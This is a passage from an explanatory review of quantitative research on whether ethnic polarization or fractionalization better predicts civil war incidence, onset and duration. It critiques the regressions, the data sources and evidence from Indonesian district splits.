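But the gap between the two indices is less certain than the table suggests. On its own, fractionalization only just misses the usual cutoff for statistical significance. In the joint regression, the two coefficients differ by 2.11, which is only about 1.5 times the standard error of the difference if the errors in the two estimates are independent. They probably aren't, because when two predictors overlap, an error that raises one estimate tends to lower the other, which makes the difference even less certain. So the data favor polarization but don't show conclusively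 that its effect is larger.

### How well the result holds up

Montalvo and Reynal-Querol tested several simpler measures of a large minority facing a majority. One was "dominance", meaning that the largest group has between 45 and 90 percent of the population. Collier had chosen that range because it gave the strongest statistical result, so the test favored dominance. Even so, dominance was not statistically significant on its own (z = 1.16), and polarization remained significant when they added dominance to the model. The size of the largest minority was not significant either (z = 1.32).

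The result also holds under other definitions of war. With both indices in the regression, the coefficient on polarization is 2.05 when the threshold is 25 deaths a year and 2.33 when it is 1,000. Montalvo and Reynal-Querol point out that the coefficient rises with the intensity of the conflict, but the difference of 0.28 is small relative to the standard errors, which are around 1. On Fearon and Laitin's list of wars, the coefficient is 1.95 and only just significant.

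A country's polarization score is the same in every period, so its eight periods are not independent observations. Montalvo and Reynal-Querol adjusted their standard errors for this. They also ran a regression in which each country appears once and the outcome is whether it had a civil war at any time in the forty years. Only 90 countries had the necessary data, but the coefficient on polarization was 3.35, with a z-score of 2.46. When they replaced polarization with fractionalization, the z-score was 1.57.

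The results for religion were less stable. Neither religious polarization nor religious fractionalization was significant when included alone. When both were included, polarization had a coefficient of 3.90, which was barely significant, and fractionalization had a coefficient of −4.97. Montalvo and Reynal-Querol interpret this as a sign that many small religious groups find it hard to coordinate. They compared Sri Lanka and South Korea, which both have religious polarization of 0.72. Sri Lanka had a civil war, but South Korea, where religious fractionalization is much higher, did not.

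A more mundane explanation is that the two religious indices have a correlation of 0.95. When two predictors are that similar, a regression often gives them large coefficients with opposite signs that mostly cancel out. Including both indices nearly triples the standard error on religious polarization. For the ethnic indices, which have a correlation of 0.61, the increase is only about 30 percent.

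Polarization is no longer statistically significant when sub-Saharan Africa is excluded and both indices are included. Montalvo and Reynal-Querol attribute this to fractionalization, which they say adds nothing itself but makes the estimate for polarization less precise. The results partly support this explanation, since the coefficient on polarization drops only from 2.28 to 1.98 while its standard error grows from about 1.0 to 1.5. When they leave out fractionalization, polarization is significant outside sub-Saharan Africa too (z = 2.60).

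But we can't tell from that regression which index is better. The two indices disagree most in the 16 countries that the paper's appendix lists with fractionalization above 0.8, and all of these but India and the Philippines are in sub-Saharan Africa. Outside Africa, more fractionalized countries also tend to be more polarized, so it is hard to separate the two in a regression. The case for preferring polarization therefore depends heavily on African countries with many small groups. The result does hold with controls for world region, so it isn't simply due to Africa having more or fewer wars on average than other places.

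### Countries that fit and countries that don't

The paper also offers a striking count: nine of the ten most ethnically polarized countries had a civil war, against only four of the ten most fractionalized. This comes from a 2002 version of the paper covering 1960 to 1995, and it does not match the scores in the published appendix. The ten highest scores there are:

| Country | RQ |
|---|---|
| Jordan | 0.98 |
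| Kuwait | 0.98 |
| Saint Lucia | 0.96 |
| Guatemala | 0.96 |
| Grenada | 0.95 |
| Fiji | 0.93 |
| Morocco | 0.90 |
| Belgium | 0.87 |
| Guinea | 0.84 |
| Trinidad and Tobago | 0.84 |

Kuwait, Saint Lucia and Belgium had no civil war in these years (Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990 was a war between states), so the count on this ranking cannot be nine out of ten. Guatemala and Morocco did have long conflicts. Trinidad and Tobago had one year of conflict with more than 25 deaths, according to the list Esteban and colleagues used.

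The other half of the claim has the same problem. At least five of the ten most fractionalized countries in the appendix, not four, had well-known civil wars before 2000 (Uganda, India, Liberia, Nigeria and the Philippines).

The count doesn't refute the regression, because only the regression adjusts for income and population. Many of the most fractionalized countries are poor, and several of the most polarized are tiny islands where a conflict could hardly kill 1,000 people. But the count doesn't support polarization either, and it is probably best to ignore it.

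The evidence from countries farther down the list is just as mixed. Afghanistan (0.79), Ethiopia (0.78) and Sri Lanka (0.75) are well above the average of 0.51 and had long wars. But El Salvador (0.28), like Rwanda, is below average, and it had a civil war through the 1980s.

Some cases fit the theory for reasons that have little to do with it. Peru scores 0.82 on ethnic polarization and Colombia 0.79, and both had long wars, but the main rebel movements were Marxist and did not fight on behalf of an ethnic group. Because the regression counts every civil war, these two cases strengthen the link between polarization and war as much as Sri Lanka does. Ethnic divisions may still have made such wars more likely or harder to end, but we can't determine that from a correlation across countries.

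### What happens with onset instead of incidence

The political scientists Gerald Schneider and Nina Wiesehomeier objected that incidence was the wrong outcome because it mixes the start of wars with their persistence. A country already at war is far more likely to be at war next year than a country at peace, so a single long war can account for many of the positive cases. In an early version of their critique, they called the polarization result an artifact of using incidence.

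Schneider and Wiesehomeier (2010), in *Diversity, Conflict and Growth*, started with the original data, where missing values left 117 usable countries, and dropped periods in which an earlier war was continuing. This left 780 observations with 47 war onsets, and more than half of those wars continued into another five-year period. They also ran yearly regressions using James Fearon's list of ethnic groups instead, with added controls for how long each country had been at peace. All of these regressions include both F and RQ.

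| Data | Outcome | Coefficient on RQ | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-year periods, original groups | Incidence, 1,000 deaths in total | 2.29 | 1.03 |
| | Onset, 1,000 deaths in total | 0.51 | 1.11 |
| | Onset, 25 deaths a year | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Single years, Fearon's groups | Incidence, 1,000 deaths in total | 1.85 | 0.70 |
| | Onset, 1,000 deaths in total | 1.06 | 0.75 |
| | Onset, 25 deaths a year | 1.05 | 0.52 |

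Polarization is significant for incidence in both datasets. For onset, it is significant only in the last row, where the coefficient is slightly less than half the original 2.29. At that size, a rise of 0.24 in polarization increases the odds of a conflict starting by about 29 percent, compared with 73 percent for the original incidence result.

Schneider and Wiesehomeier concluded that polarized countries do not face a substantially higher risk of a war breaking out, but their results are too imprecise to rule one out. The 95 percent confidence interval around 0.51 runs from about −1.7 to 2.7, so it includes both zero and the original estimate. With so few onsets, the regression could easily miss a real effect.

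The coefficients in the last two rows are practically the same (1.05 and 1.06), so it is also misleading to say that polarization affects minor conflicts but not larger ones. The standard errors differ because the lower threshold gives about twice as many onsets (142 against 71 in a related analysis of the same data). The most natural reading is that polarization has a moderate effect on onset at both thresholds, but there were too few large wars to detect it at the higher one.

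That related analysis estimated how quickly countries at peace fall into war. Going from no polarization to the maximum roughly doubled the risk of onset at either threshold, but neither estimate was statistically significant. For incidence at the higher threshold, the same change increased the risk tenfold.

The forty-year comparison in the 2005 paper counts a country with one long war only once, and polarization was still significant. This suggests that the result did not come entirely from counting the same wars repeatedly. Duration could still have played some part, since a long war has more time to reach 1,000 deaths. The regression also did not control for fractionalization.

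Neither index clearly predicts the onset of larger wars better than the other. In the five-year onset regression for these wars, fractionalization has a higher coefficient than polarization (1.37 against 0.51), but neither is significant. In the yearly data, fractionalization's coefficient is close to zero.

### Which groups to count

Schneider and Wiesehomeier also disputed how Montalvo and Reynal-Querol had classified people, especially by religion. The original data grouped Protestants and Catholics together as Christians and treated syncretic cults, which mix elements of several religions, as a separate group. Schneider and Wiesehomeier split the Christians and dropped the syncretic category. Britain's religious polarization score then rose from 0.14 to 0.55, which better fits the conflict in Northern Ireland, and Peru's fell from 0.88 to 0.36. With the new scores, religion no longer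 helped to predict incidence.

The ethnic result is more robust. Scores based on Fearon's list have a correlation of 0.8 with the original scores, and the main findings held when Schneider and Wiesehomeier used the Fearon-based scores in the original regression.

The two teams disagree about a third list, which Alberto Alesina and colleagues published in 2003. Montalvo and Reynal-Querol reported that polarization calculated from it predicts incidence, with a coefficient of 1.93 and a z-score of 2.32. Schneider and Wiesehomeier found no significant positive effect with any definition of conflict. They could not find the source of the difference because they did not know which groups the other team had included. Comparing the two sets of scores country by country could resolve this. Until someone does, the claim that the result holds across all the main sources is in doubt.

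The published scores contain at least one error. The appendix gives Panama a polarization (RQ) of 0.586 and a fractionalization (F) of 0.048, but RQ can never be more than twice F. This may only be a misprint that never entered the regressions.

### Adding the distance between groups

Esteban and colleagues returned to onset in 2012 with P, the version of polarization that includes distances. They approximated the distance between two groups by how early their languages separated on the tree of language families. The tree has up to 15 levels of branching, and if two languages share b branches, the distance between them is

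distance = 1 − (b/15)^0.05

Because the exponent is small, the measure mostly records whether two groups' languages come from different families. Spanish and Basque share no branches, so their distance is 1. Spanish and Catalan share seven, so their distance is about 0.04. Even two languages that share only one branch are just 0.13 apart.

This changes the ranking of countries considerably. French and Dutch are both Indo-European, so Belgium drops from eighth place on RQ to around the middle on P, which looks like an improvement. But Hutu and Tutsi in Rwanda speak the same language, so the distance between them is zero and the division that led to the genocide adds nothing to the country's score.

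Esteban and colleagues defined onset as a year with at least 25 battle deaths after a minimum of two, five or eight years without conflict. They tested each definition with two lists of groups, one from Fearon and one from *Ethnologue*, a catalog of the world's languages. The data run from 1960 to 2008, and the table gives coefficients with p-values in brackets. A p-value below 0.05 is significant by convention.

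| Years of peace before onset | P, Fearon's groups | F, Fearon's groups | P, *Ethnologue* | F, *Ethnologue* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.85 (<0.001) | 0.94 (0.050) | 8.83 (<0.001) | 0.39 (0.336) |
| 5 | 7.41 (<0.001) | 0.72 (0.139) | 8.84 (<0.001) | 0.20 (0.602) |
| 8 | 7.26 (<0.001) | 0.62 (0.204) | 8.71 (<0.001) | 0.15 (0.702) |

Polarization predicts onset in every version. In Esteban and colleagues' table, fractionalization is borderline significant in one column and not significant in the other five, although they describe it as generally significant here too, but less strongly.

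These coefficients look much bigger than the earlier ones partly because P has only a quarter of RQ's range. Dividing the first coefficient by four gives about 1.96 on RQ's scale, which is close to the original result for incidence and nearly twice the coefficient Schneider and Wiesehomeier found for minor conflicts.

Yet the two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Esteban and colleagues used the 25-death threshold, and Schneider and Wiesehomeier also found a significant effect at that threshold in their yearly data. The 2012 tables have no onset results for the higher thresholds, so they don't show whether polarization predicts the start of larger wars.

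Esteban and colleagues put limited weight on onset because their theory does not cover the decision to start a conflict. They also doubt that the 25-death threshold marks the start of a conflict, since talks may have collapsed or an insurgency may have begun well before then. This objection to how researchers date onsets is reasonable, but it applies equally to favorable results.

A direct comparison in the same paper suggests that distances are worth including when the data divide groups finely. For incidence, with Fearon's groups, a 0/1 version of polarization (RQ without the multiplication by four) did about as well as P, and both were significant when entered together. With *Ethnologue*, the 0/1 version was not significant (p = 0.56), while P remained highly significant. *Ethnologue* lists 291 languages in Mexico, where Fearon lists four groups, and a 0/1 measure treats all 291 as equally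 distant from one another.

A researcher can either decide in advance which divisions matter and use RQ, or start from a raw list of languages and use the distances between them to determine which divisions matter. The first approach depends on the judgment of whoever lists the groups. The second avoids that but misses divisions that don't follow language, like Rwanda's.

### Polarization and the length of wars

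If polarization affects incidence more than onset, it should also be associated with longer wars. Montalvo and Reynal-Querol tested this in *Ethnic Polarization and the Duration of Civil Wars* (2007), using data on 117 wars in 74 countries between 1960 and 1999. They used the 25-death threshold and treated a war as over after two years of peace. The average war lasted about seven years, and 20 were still going when the data ended.

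Montalvo and Reynal-Querol used a duration model, which estimates how likely a war is to end at each point, given that it has lasted that long. With both indices included, more polarized countries had significantly longer wars, while fractionalization made no clear difference. The result held when they controlled for world region, used another type of duration model, or looked only at larger wars, although only 43 of the larger wars had complete data. They reached the same conclusion in the published version (2010).

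The 2007 paper gives two different figures for the effect of going from no polarization to the maximum, and neither quite matches its model. One passage says this adds 7.9 years to the median war, and another says it doubles the war's length. The 7.9 years comes from applying the slope at the average war across the whole range of the index, but in the model polarization multiplies a war's length rather than adding a fixed number of years. The coefficients imply that an increase of 0.24 in polarization lengthens the median war by a little over half, from about 4.3 years to 6.7. Going from no polarization to the maximum would make it more than six times as long, but hardly any two countries differ that much.

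Their explanation is that fighting reveals how strong each side is. Suppose a small minority overestimates how many fighters it can raise. A few battles will correct the mistake, and the minority may soon settle. If the two sides are nearly equal, each can reasonably expect to win, and it takes many more battles to learn otherwise. This explanation is similar to bargaining theories with incomplete information, and it doesn't require either side to be irrational.

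Like the contest model, this explanation works best if population shares closely reflect military strength. But in Peru's war, for example, the two armies did not correspond to the two largest ethnic groups. The link between polarization and duration could be real even if this explanation is wrong.

In the same paper, Montalvo and Reynal-Querol defend using incidence because it is roughly onset multiplied by duration. They add that wars often begin with unpredictable events, and that a war that ends in weeks matters less than one that lasts for decades. Both points are fair if the aim is to explain how much war a country suffers. They also argue that onset is the wrong variable for studying the causes of war, because an earlier study had found that only population predicted it robustly. That doesn't follow, since onset could be hard to predict and still be the right variable for studying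 causes.

Their formula gives a rough estimate of how much of the effect comes from onset and how much from duration. Because the formula multiplies the two, their effects add on a logarithmic scale. The duration model implies an effect of about 1.85 for the full range of RQ, and Schneider and Wiesehomeier's onset estimates for RQ run from 0.51 to 1.06. The sum is between 2.4 and 2.9, reasonably close to the 2.29 that Montalvo and Reynal-Querol found for incidence. On these numbers, onset accounts for between a fifth and just over a third of the effect, and duration for the rest. The larger onset estimates from 2012 would put onset's share closer to half. The regressions cover different years and use different thresholds, so none of these shares is precise.

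Longer wars are not necessarily more intense. Schneider and Wiesehomeier cite a 2006 study by the political scientist Bethany Lacina, who found that civil wars in polarized societies had fewer battle deaths. She used a yes-or-no measure of polarization, which is cruder than RQ or P, but her finding does not fit well with a theory in which polarization makes groups fight harder.

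## Does the answer depend on what the groups are fighting over?

The contest model predicts that polarization matters most when groups fight over something like political power, and that fractionalization matters most when they fight over something like oil. A regression that pools all civil wars can't test this, because it estimates one effect of each index for all countries. Esteban and colleagues started with a pooled regression, then let the effects vary with what a winner would probably gain in each country.

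Their data cover 138 countries from 1960 to 2008, mostly in five-year periods, which gives 1,125 observations. The main outcome is conflict incidence, using a threshold of 25 battle deaths a year. The regressions control for conflict in the previous period and the usual factors, such as income and population.

### Both indices matter in the pooled regression

Moving from the 20th to the 80th percentile of polarization raises the probability of conflict from about 13 to 29 percent, with all other variables at their averages. The same move in fractionalization raises it from about 12 to 25 percent. For wars with at least 1,000 deaths in a year, the probability rises from under 3 percent to almost 10 percent for polarization, and from about 3 to 6 percent for fractionalization.

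Montalvo and Reynal-Querol had found almost no effect of fractionalization once they included polarization. The difference depends on the measure of polarization and the list of groups. The table gives coefficients with p-values in brackets. "Sizes only" means the RQ index divided by four.

| List of groups | Polarization measure | Polarization | Fractionalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fearon | P | 7.39 (0.001) | 1.30 (0.012) |
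| Fearon | Sizes only | 7.13 (0.004) | 0.45 (0.493) |
| *Ethnologue* | P | 8.26 (0.001) | 0.64 (0.130) |
| *Ethnologue* | Sizes only | 1.09 (0.560) | 0.63 (0.192) |

Fractionalization is significant only in the first row. The second row is close to the 2005 regression and gives much the same result. P is significant with both lists.

The result for fractionalization may also depend on an unusual control variable. Esteban and colleagues controlled for the average distance between two randomly chosen people, divided by the country's population, which is one of the formula's two small terms for selfish motives. Its coefficient was −4.80 (p = 0.068). They took the negative sign to mean that groups in conflict are very cohesive, and that members may even care more about the group's gains than their own.

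The estimate rules out that interpretation because, relative to the coefficient on P, it is about 650,000 times larger than the model allows. The variable is only large in countries with small populations, so it probably captures something else about small, diverse countries.

In a second 2012 article, *Ethnicity and Conflict: Theory and Facts*, Esteban and colleagues left this term out and controlled for world region and time period. The coefficient on fractionalization was 0.93 (p = 0.070). It was 1.85 (p = 0.002) in a similar regression in their online appendix that included the term and controlled for region. Controlling for time made almost no difference in other versions, so the missing term is the most likely reason for the lower coefficient. Polarization was highly significant in both regressions.

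### Why the distances come from languages

The theory defines the distance between two groups as how much one would lose by living under the other's preferred policies. Nobody has data on this loss for hundreds of ethnic groups. Surveys could measure antagonism instead, but people who have recently fought a war are likely to report more antagonism, so the war would be causing the measured distance.

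Language trees largely avoid this problem because most of their branches are far older than modern wars. Indo-European languages, for example, separated from other families around 9,000 years ago. Esteban and colleagues argue that populations that split long ago have had more time to develop different cultures, though they concede that language is an imperfect proxy for what people want.

Researchers also have to decide how much weight to give small differences between languages. Raising the exponent in the distance formula from 0.05 to the 0.5 that Fearon had used would put Spanish and Catalan 0.32 apart instead of 0.04. A wide range of exponents fits the conflict data about equally well with Fearon's groups, but with *Ethnologue* the fit gets worse quickly as the exponent rises. *Ethnologue* lists 6,912 living languages, and few wars are fought between speakers of closely related ones,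 so giving those small differences very little weight improves the fit.

If the two halves of a country speak languages as close as Spanish and Catalan, the sizes-only index is at its maximum of 0.25, but P, which also accounts for the distance between the languages, is only about 0.01.

But including distances in the measure doesn't undo the effect of splitting a group into too many parts. Suppose half the population speaks one language and the other half speaks a language from a different family, so P is 0.25. If a list divides the second half into five equal groups with closely related languages, P falls to 0.15, even though those speakers may think of themselves as one people.

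Fractionalization ignores distances, so an overly fine list distorts it more. This is a reason not to give too much weight to its poor performance with *Ethnologue*. The theory concerns the shares of groups that would fight together, which a catalog of languages doesn't provide. But the evidence for fractionalization then depends on Fearon's judgment about which groups count. Fearon tried not to let past conflicts influence his list, but the divisions people recognize today may partly result from those conflicts.

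### Testing the difference between public and private prizes

To estimate the publicness of the prize in each country, Esteban and colleagues used autocracy to represent the public part and oil to represent the private part. Their reasoning was that controlling the state is worth more when rulers face few limits, and that oil revenue is easy for a winner to seize. The estimate is

Λ = (A × income) / (A × income + oil)

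where A is an autocracy score from 0 to 1, income is income per head, and oil is the value of oil reserves per head. The autocracy score is the average of four yes-or-no markers, for weak limits on the executive, autocratic institutions, few political rights and few civil liberties. Multiplying it by income puts both parts in money terms.

The regression then includes P multiplied by Λ, F multiplied by (1 − Λ), and each index alone. Both products are significant, with coefficients of 17.38 (p = 0.001) and 2.53 (p = 0.003), but neither index is significant alone. The next table uses these estimates to show how much a rise of one standard deviation in each index multiplies the odds of conflict.

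| Estimated publicness (Λ) | Polarization | Fractionalization |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (private) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 1 (public) | 2.1 | 1.2 |

The theory predicts this pattern. Esteban and colleagues also tested other measures of publicness. They dropped the four autocracy markers one at a time, replaced oil reserves with oil production, and changed the weight of autocracy relative to oil. Both combined terms remained significant.

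The evidence is stronger for polarization than for fractionalization. Where the prize is entirely private, the 95 percent confidence interval for the coefficient on polarization runs from about −11 to 5, which excludes the pooled estimate of 7.39. Where the prize is entirely public, the interval for fractionalization runs from about −0.4 to 1.9, which includes its pooled estimate of 1.30. So the data can't rule out that fractionalization matters just as much in countries where the theory predicts no effect. With controls for region and period, the combined term for fractionalization was only marginally significant (p = 0.097), although it was highly significant when the outcome was a broader index of unrest that includes riots, strikes and assassinations.

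The formula gives P × Λ and F × (1 − Λ) the same weight, but one estimated coefficient is about seven times the other. This doesn't refute the formula, because language distance has no natural unit and a different scale would change the coefficient on P. The regression therefore tests whether each index matters in the countries where the formula predicts it will, but not whether the formula gets their relative importance right.

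### Do autocracy and oil measure the prize?

For countries with little oil, Λ mainly separates democracies from autocracies. A country with none of the four autocracy markers gets a Λ of 0 even if its oil reserves are worth only one dollar per person, while an autocracy with no oil gets a Λ of 1 even if the ruling group has little interest in imposing its religion or language.

Much of the result could therefore be restated without mentioning prizes. Polarization predicts conflict in autocracies, while fractionalization predicts it in democracies and oil-rich countries. The contest model is one possible explanation. Another is that an autocracy may have no peaceful way for two large groups to share power or take turns governing, in which case the institutions would matter more than the value of the prize.

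Real wars are also hard to classify because most involve both private and public prizes. Mayoral and Ray point out that people seized land during the ethnic violence in Rwanda, and that Sudan's second civil war was about oil as well as religion and culture. Government jobs can be either kind of prize. A fixed number of posts is a private prize, but a rule that favors one group in all public hiring is closer to a public one.

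Neither index is significant on its own. Esteban and colleagues also conclude from this that ethnicity matters as a tool for gaining power and resources, and that ancient hatreds have little to do with it. But their theory counts the satisfaction of avenging a past defeat as part of the public prize. The same regression result would appear if autocracies tended to have more bitter ethnic relations. Telling these explanations apart would require measuring hatred separately from the rewards of power.

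### The test of cohesion

The model also predicts that both indices matter more when groups are more cohesive. To test this, Esteban and colleagues averaged each country's answers to six questions from the 2005 World Values Survey, a set of national opinion surveys. The questions asked about helping people nearby, behaving properly, following tradition, feeling part of the local community, and the importance of politics and religion. They then multiplied the two combined terms by each country's average score.

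Only 53 countries had the necessary data, leaving 447 observations. Both terms were still significant, with p-values of 0.021 for polarization and 0.013 for fractionalization.

This is weak evidence about cohesion, because the score hardly varies. Its average is 0.73 and its standard deviation is 0.07, so multiplying by it is almost like multiplying by a constant. The terms could be significant even if cohesion had no effect, because publicness matters in these 53 countries too. A better test would have included the terms both with and without the cohesion score in the same regression.

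The questions also don't measure α well, because it concerns people's own ethnic group, and someone can be devoted to their neighbors but indifferent to an ethnic cause. One national average can't show whether a country's large groups are less cohesive than its small ones, and that difference strongly affects the model's comparison of two groups with ten. The survey also took place near the end of the study period, which began in 1960, so earlier wars may have affected the answers.

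The results are also fragile. In Esteban and colleagues' appendix, the polarization term lost significance when they left out either of two autocracy markers (p = 0.17 and 0.32) or let the effects vary randomly between countries (p = 0.30). The fractionalization term held up better in those tests, but it lost significance for armed conflict when they controlled for region and period (p = 0.16). Esteban and Mayoral reprint this last result in their survey, although they describe both terms as significant in the text.

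### Which groups fight?

A country-level index can't show which groups are fighting. If fractionalization matters because small groups fight over oil, small groups with oil should be the ones in conflict. Mayoral and Ray tested this by studying groups directly.

In their model, one group faces the rest of society and can either accept an equal division of the prize or fight for all of it. When the prize is private, such as oil revenue, an equal division gives everyone the same amount, so a group with 10 percent of the population gets 10 percent of the revenue. In the simplest version of the model, that group would have a 25 percent chance of winning a fight, and its expected gain after the cost of war would be about 16 percent of the revenue, so it prefers to fight. A group with 30 percent of the population would expect only about 28 percent from fighting, so it prefers peace. Groups prefer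 to fight if they make up less than a quarter of the population.

When the prize is public, an equal division gives each side half of what it wants, regardless of its size. As in Esteban and Ray's two-stage model, only a group with more than about 62 percent of the population would rather fight than accept this division.

The data cover 1,475 groups in 145 countries from 1960 to 2006, counting an ethnic group that lives in two countries as two groups. The outcome is whether, in a given year, a group was in an armed conflict with the state that caused more than 25 battle deaths. This was true in about 4 percent of cases. Mayoral and Ray measure the private prize by combining the area of oil fields in a group's homeland with the world oil price. They measure the public prize by a country's lack of political and civil rights between 1972 and 1975, and use it only to predict conflict after 1975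 so that later wars couldn't affect it.

The study compared groups within the same country and year, so national income or a change of government can't explain the results unless it affects large and small groups differently. This is a major advantage over comparing whole countries.

Group size alone had no clear relationship with conflict. Once Mayoral and Ray took oil into account, larger groups were more likely to be in conflict if they had no oil, and less likely if they had a lot of it. The relationship turned negative only in the upper half of groups with oil, ranked by the value of that oil. It was also more positive in countries with fewer rights. When the regression included both oil and rights, the p-values for these differences were 0.022 and 0.036, respectively.

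An increase of one standard deviation in a group's size (23 percentage points) lowers the probability of conflict by 4.03 percent where rights are fully protected and the group's homeland has a great deal of oil. The same increase raises the probability by 5.5 percent where rights are at their lowest and the homeland has no oil. These changes are relative to a base rate of 4 percent, so the second is a rise from about 4.0 to 4.2 percent.

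This is the effect in a single year, holding the previous year's conflict fixed. Conflict is very persistent in these data, with a coefficient of 0.90 on the previous year's conflict, so a difference of 0.2 percentage points that recurs every year eventually adds up to about 2.4 points, more than half the base rate. The result is better described as a moderate long-run effect than as a negligible or very large one.

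### How strong is the evidence about groups?

Oil might help small groups fight by paying for weapons. Mayoral and Ray reply that this would weaken the advantage of large groups but not reverse it, whereas in the data small groups with oil were more likely to fight than large ones. Small groups might also rebel because they are more often excluded from power, but the results were similar when the sample included only excluded groups. When Mayoral and Ray held oil per person constant, larger groups were more likely to fight. This fits the theory well, because a private prize should favor small groups only because each member gets a larger share.

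The results depend partly on one region. East and Central Africa provide 15 percent of the observations but 30 percent of those with conflict. Without this region, neither the oil result nor the rights result is significant when the regression includes both. Dropping so many conflicts makes any estimate less precise, so the theory may still hold elsewhere, but the evidence from other regions is weak.

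The evidence for public prizes also depends on how the prizes are measured. The result is no longer statistically significant if a group's share of the country's land replaces oil as the measure of the private prize (p = 0.26), or if child mortality replaces the lack of rights as the measure of the public one (p = 0.14).

The data are also poorly suited to testing the public part of the theory, which concerns groups with a clear majority. The average group in the sample has only 10 percent of the population. The regression shows that larger groups are more prone to conflict where rights are scarce, which is broadly consistent with the model, but it doesn't test the claim that majorities rebel against an equal division of power.

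### Newer evidence on distance

Both studies infer what groups want from the conditions around them. Guarnieri (2025), in *Cultural Distance and Ethnic Civil Conflict*, instead studied fighting over government power in Africa. When one ethnic group replaces another in government, every other group's linguistic distance from the rulers can change. Guarnieri could therefore compare the same group at different times, which removes the influence of anything fixed about it, such as mountainous terrain.

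Groups were more likely to fight over government power when their language was more distant from the rulers' language. Guarnieri attributes this to disagreement about which public goods the government should provide and who should receive them. The finding supports the claim that distance matters for public prizes, and the study has a better design than a comparison of countries. The study doesn't test whether distance is irrelevant for private prizes.

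The distance between groups may matter even when the prize is private. According to Esteban and Mayoral, the economists Francesco Caselli and Wilbur John Coleman argued in 2013 that distance makes it harder for members of a losing group to pass as winners. If so, distance would help the winners keep a private prize, such as an oil field's revenue, to themselves and so make it more worth fighting for. The contest model leaves this out because it assumes that winners can always exclude losers.

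*Cultural Distance Between Subnational Regions is Associated With Higher Conflict* challenges the emphasis on ethnic distance more directly. It used survey answers from more than 260,000 people in 95 countries between 2005 and 2022 to measure how much groups differ in their values. Across 54,600 versions of the analysis, larger differences between regions predicted a greater risk of civil conflict, while differences between ethnic groups mostly did not.

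This doesn't directly contradict Guarnieri, who measured distance from the group in power, not the average distance between groups. Past conflict could also have partly shaped the survey answers, a problem that linguistic distance was meant to avoid. Still, the finding suggests that cultural differences may be more dangerous when they coincide with geography.

Geography could also explain the effect of fractionalization. *Ethnic diversity and conflict* notes that minorities in highly fractionalized countries tend to live in particular regions, so a country with low polarization overall can contain many highly polarized regions. In a country with ten equally populous regions, each split evenly between two groups that live nowhere else, the national RQ index is only 0.19 and F is 0.95, but every region has an RQ of 1. If fighting broke out between the two groups in several regions, it would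 appear in a national regression as an effect of fractionalization, even if none of the groups was fighting over a private prize.

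## When the mix of groups changes, does violence change with it?

Studies of districts and villages can detect divisions that a national index misses. They can also address a more basic question, whether a rise in polarization leads to more violence. Regressions that compare countries usually can't answer it, because a country's ethnic make-up changes so slowly that researchers give it a single score for the whole period they study. Such regressions can show only that polarized countries had more war.

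### Why comparing countries is not enough

Polarized countries may differ from others in ways that affect their risk of war. Mountains, for example, can keep communities apart long enough for their languages to diverge, and they give rebels somewhere to hide. A colonial government may have drawn a border around two rival peoples and recruited its army from only one of them. Researchers can use maps to control for mountains, but no dataset records everything in a country's past that could affect both its ethnic mix and its risk of war.

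War also changes the mix of groups. If two groups each make up half of a country and a war drives out three-quarters of one of them, the country becomes split 80–20 and its RQ falls from 1.00 to 0.64. A researcher who takes group sizes from a later census will understate how polarized the country was when the war began. The researcher could instead overstate it if fighting leads people who identified with many small groups to identify with two large ones.

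If the mix does change, researchers can compare a place with itself. Let v be the amount of violence in a district, p its polarization, and c the effect of everything about the district that stays the same, such as its terrain. Suppose that

v = c + b × p + u

where b is the effect of polarization and u covers other influences that vary over time. The change in violence between two dates is then

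Δv = b × Δp + Δu

The fixed part, c, cancels out even if nobody has measured it. But something else may have changed along with polarization, or the violence may have caused the change in polarization. Researchers therefore look for cases where the mix of groups changed for outside reasons, such as a government policy.

### New district borders in Indonesia

Indonesia's central government began splitting districts in the late 1990s, and the number of districts nearly doubled between 1999 and 2014. *The Political Boundaries of Ethnic Divisions* (Bazzi and Gudgeon, 2021) uses these splits to study how the mix of groups affects violence. After a split, people keep the same neighbors but compete for local office with a different set of groups.

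Splits are useful for comparing the two indices because they can push them in opposite directions. The districts in this table are invented, and each splits into two halves with equal populations:

| Old district | Each new district | F | RQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups, 50–50 | Two groups, 90–10 | 0.50 → 0.18 | 1.00 → 0.36 |
| Four equal groups | Two equal groups | 0.75 → 0.50 | 0.75 → 1.00 |
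| Six equal groups | Three equal groups | 0.83 → 0.67 | 0.56 → 0.89 |

Splitting a district never raises average fractionalization (F) when the new districts are weighted by population. If a group's share differs between the new districts, the average of its squared shares is larger than the square of its old share, so average F falls. Average RQ, however, can rise when a split replaces a district of several small groups with districts of a few large ones.

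The lower rows of the table are closer to what often happened. *Blossoming borders* (2021), the American Economic Association's summary of the study, explains that many of the smaller districts still had two or three major ethnic groups. Some of these groups also differed greatly in language or culture, which P takes into account but RQ does not.

Bazzi and Gudgeon measured violence using newspaper archives that covered more than 230,000 incidents between 2000 and 2014, and took their ethnic data from censuses. Most of the incidents ranged from burning political posters to serious attacks on a rival party's supporters. The country averaged more than 40 incidents a day, so the typical one was far below the threshold for a civil war.

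Bazzi and Gudgeon found that conflict fell when districts were split along group lines. But where the new borders increased polarization, conflict stayed the same or rose. These opposing effects help explain why, according to the AEA, splitting districts did not reduce the number of conflicts overall.

The second finding is good evidence that polarization matters, because polarization rose in places where fractionalization fell. The first is harder to attribute to one index, because a border that follows group lines always lowers fractionalization but can also lower polarization, as in the top row of the table.

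Polarization increased violence around majoritarian elections, where the winner takes the whole office, but had little effect around proportional elections, where a party's seats roughly match its votes. A group with 40 percent of the voters can expect about 40 percent of the seats on a council, but it may have no share in a mayor's office. A district's ethnic mix is the same at both kinds of election, so anyone who attributes the violence to long-standing hatred would have to explain why that hatred appears at one and not the other.

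The finding broadly fits the contest model, in which polarization matters most when groups fight over political power. But it doesn't show that the effect depends on the prize being public. Bazzi and Gudgeon describe the proportional elections as having lower stakes, so the voting rule and the value of the office change together. Conflict also seemed more intense in the new districts that had to build a capital and hire a whole administration. Much of the prize there was jobs and contracts, which are private in the model.

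Those districts also had little experience of running elections and lacked established procedures for basic tasks such as counting ballots. Some of the violence may therefore have come from weak institutions, with polarization determining where they led to fighting. Gudgeon recommends spending more on safety at the first election and on the new government's capacity.

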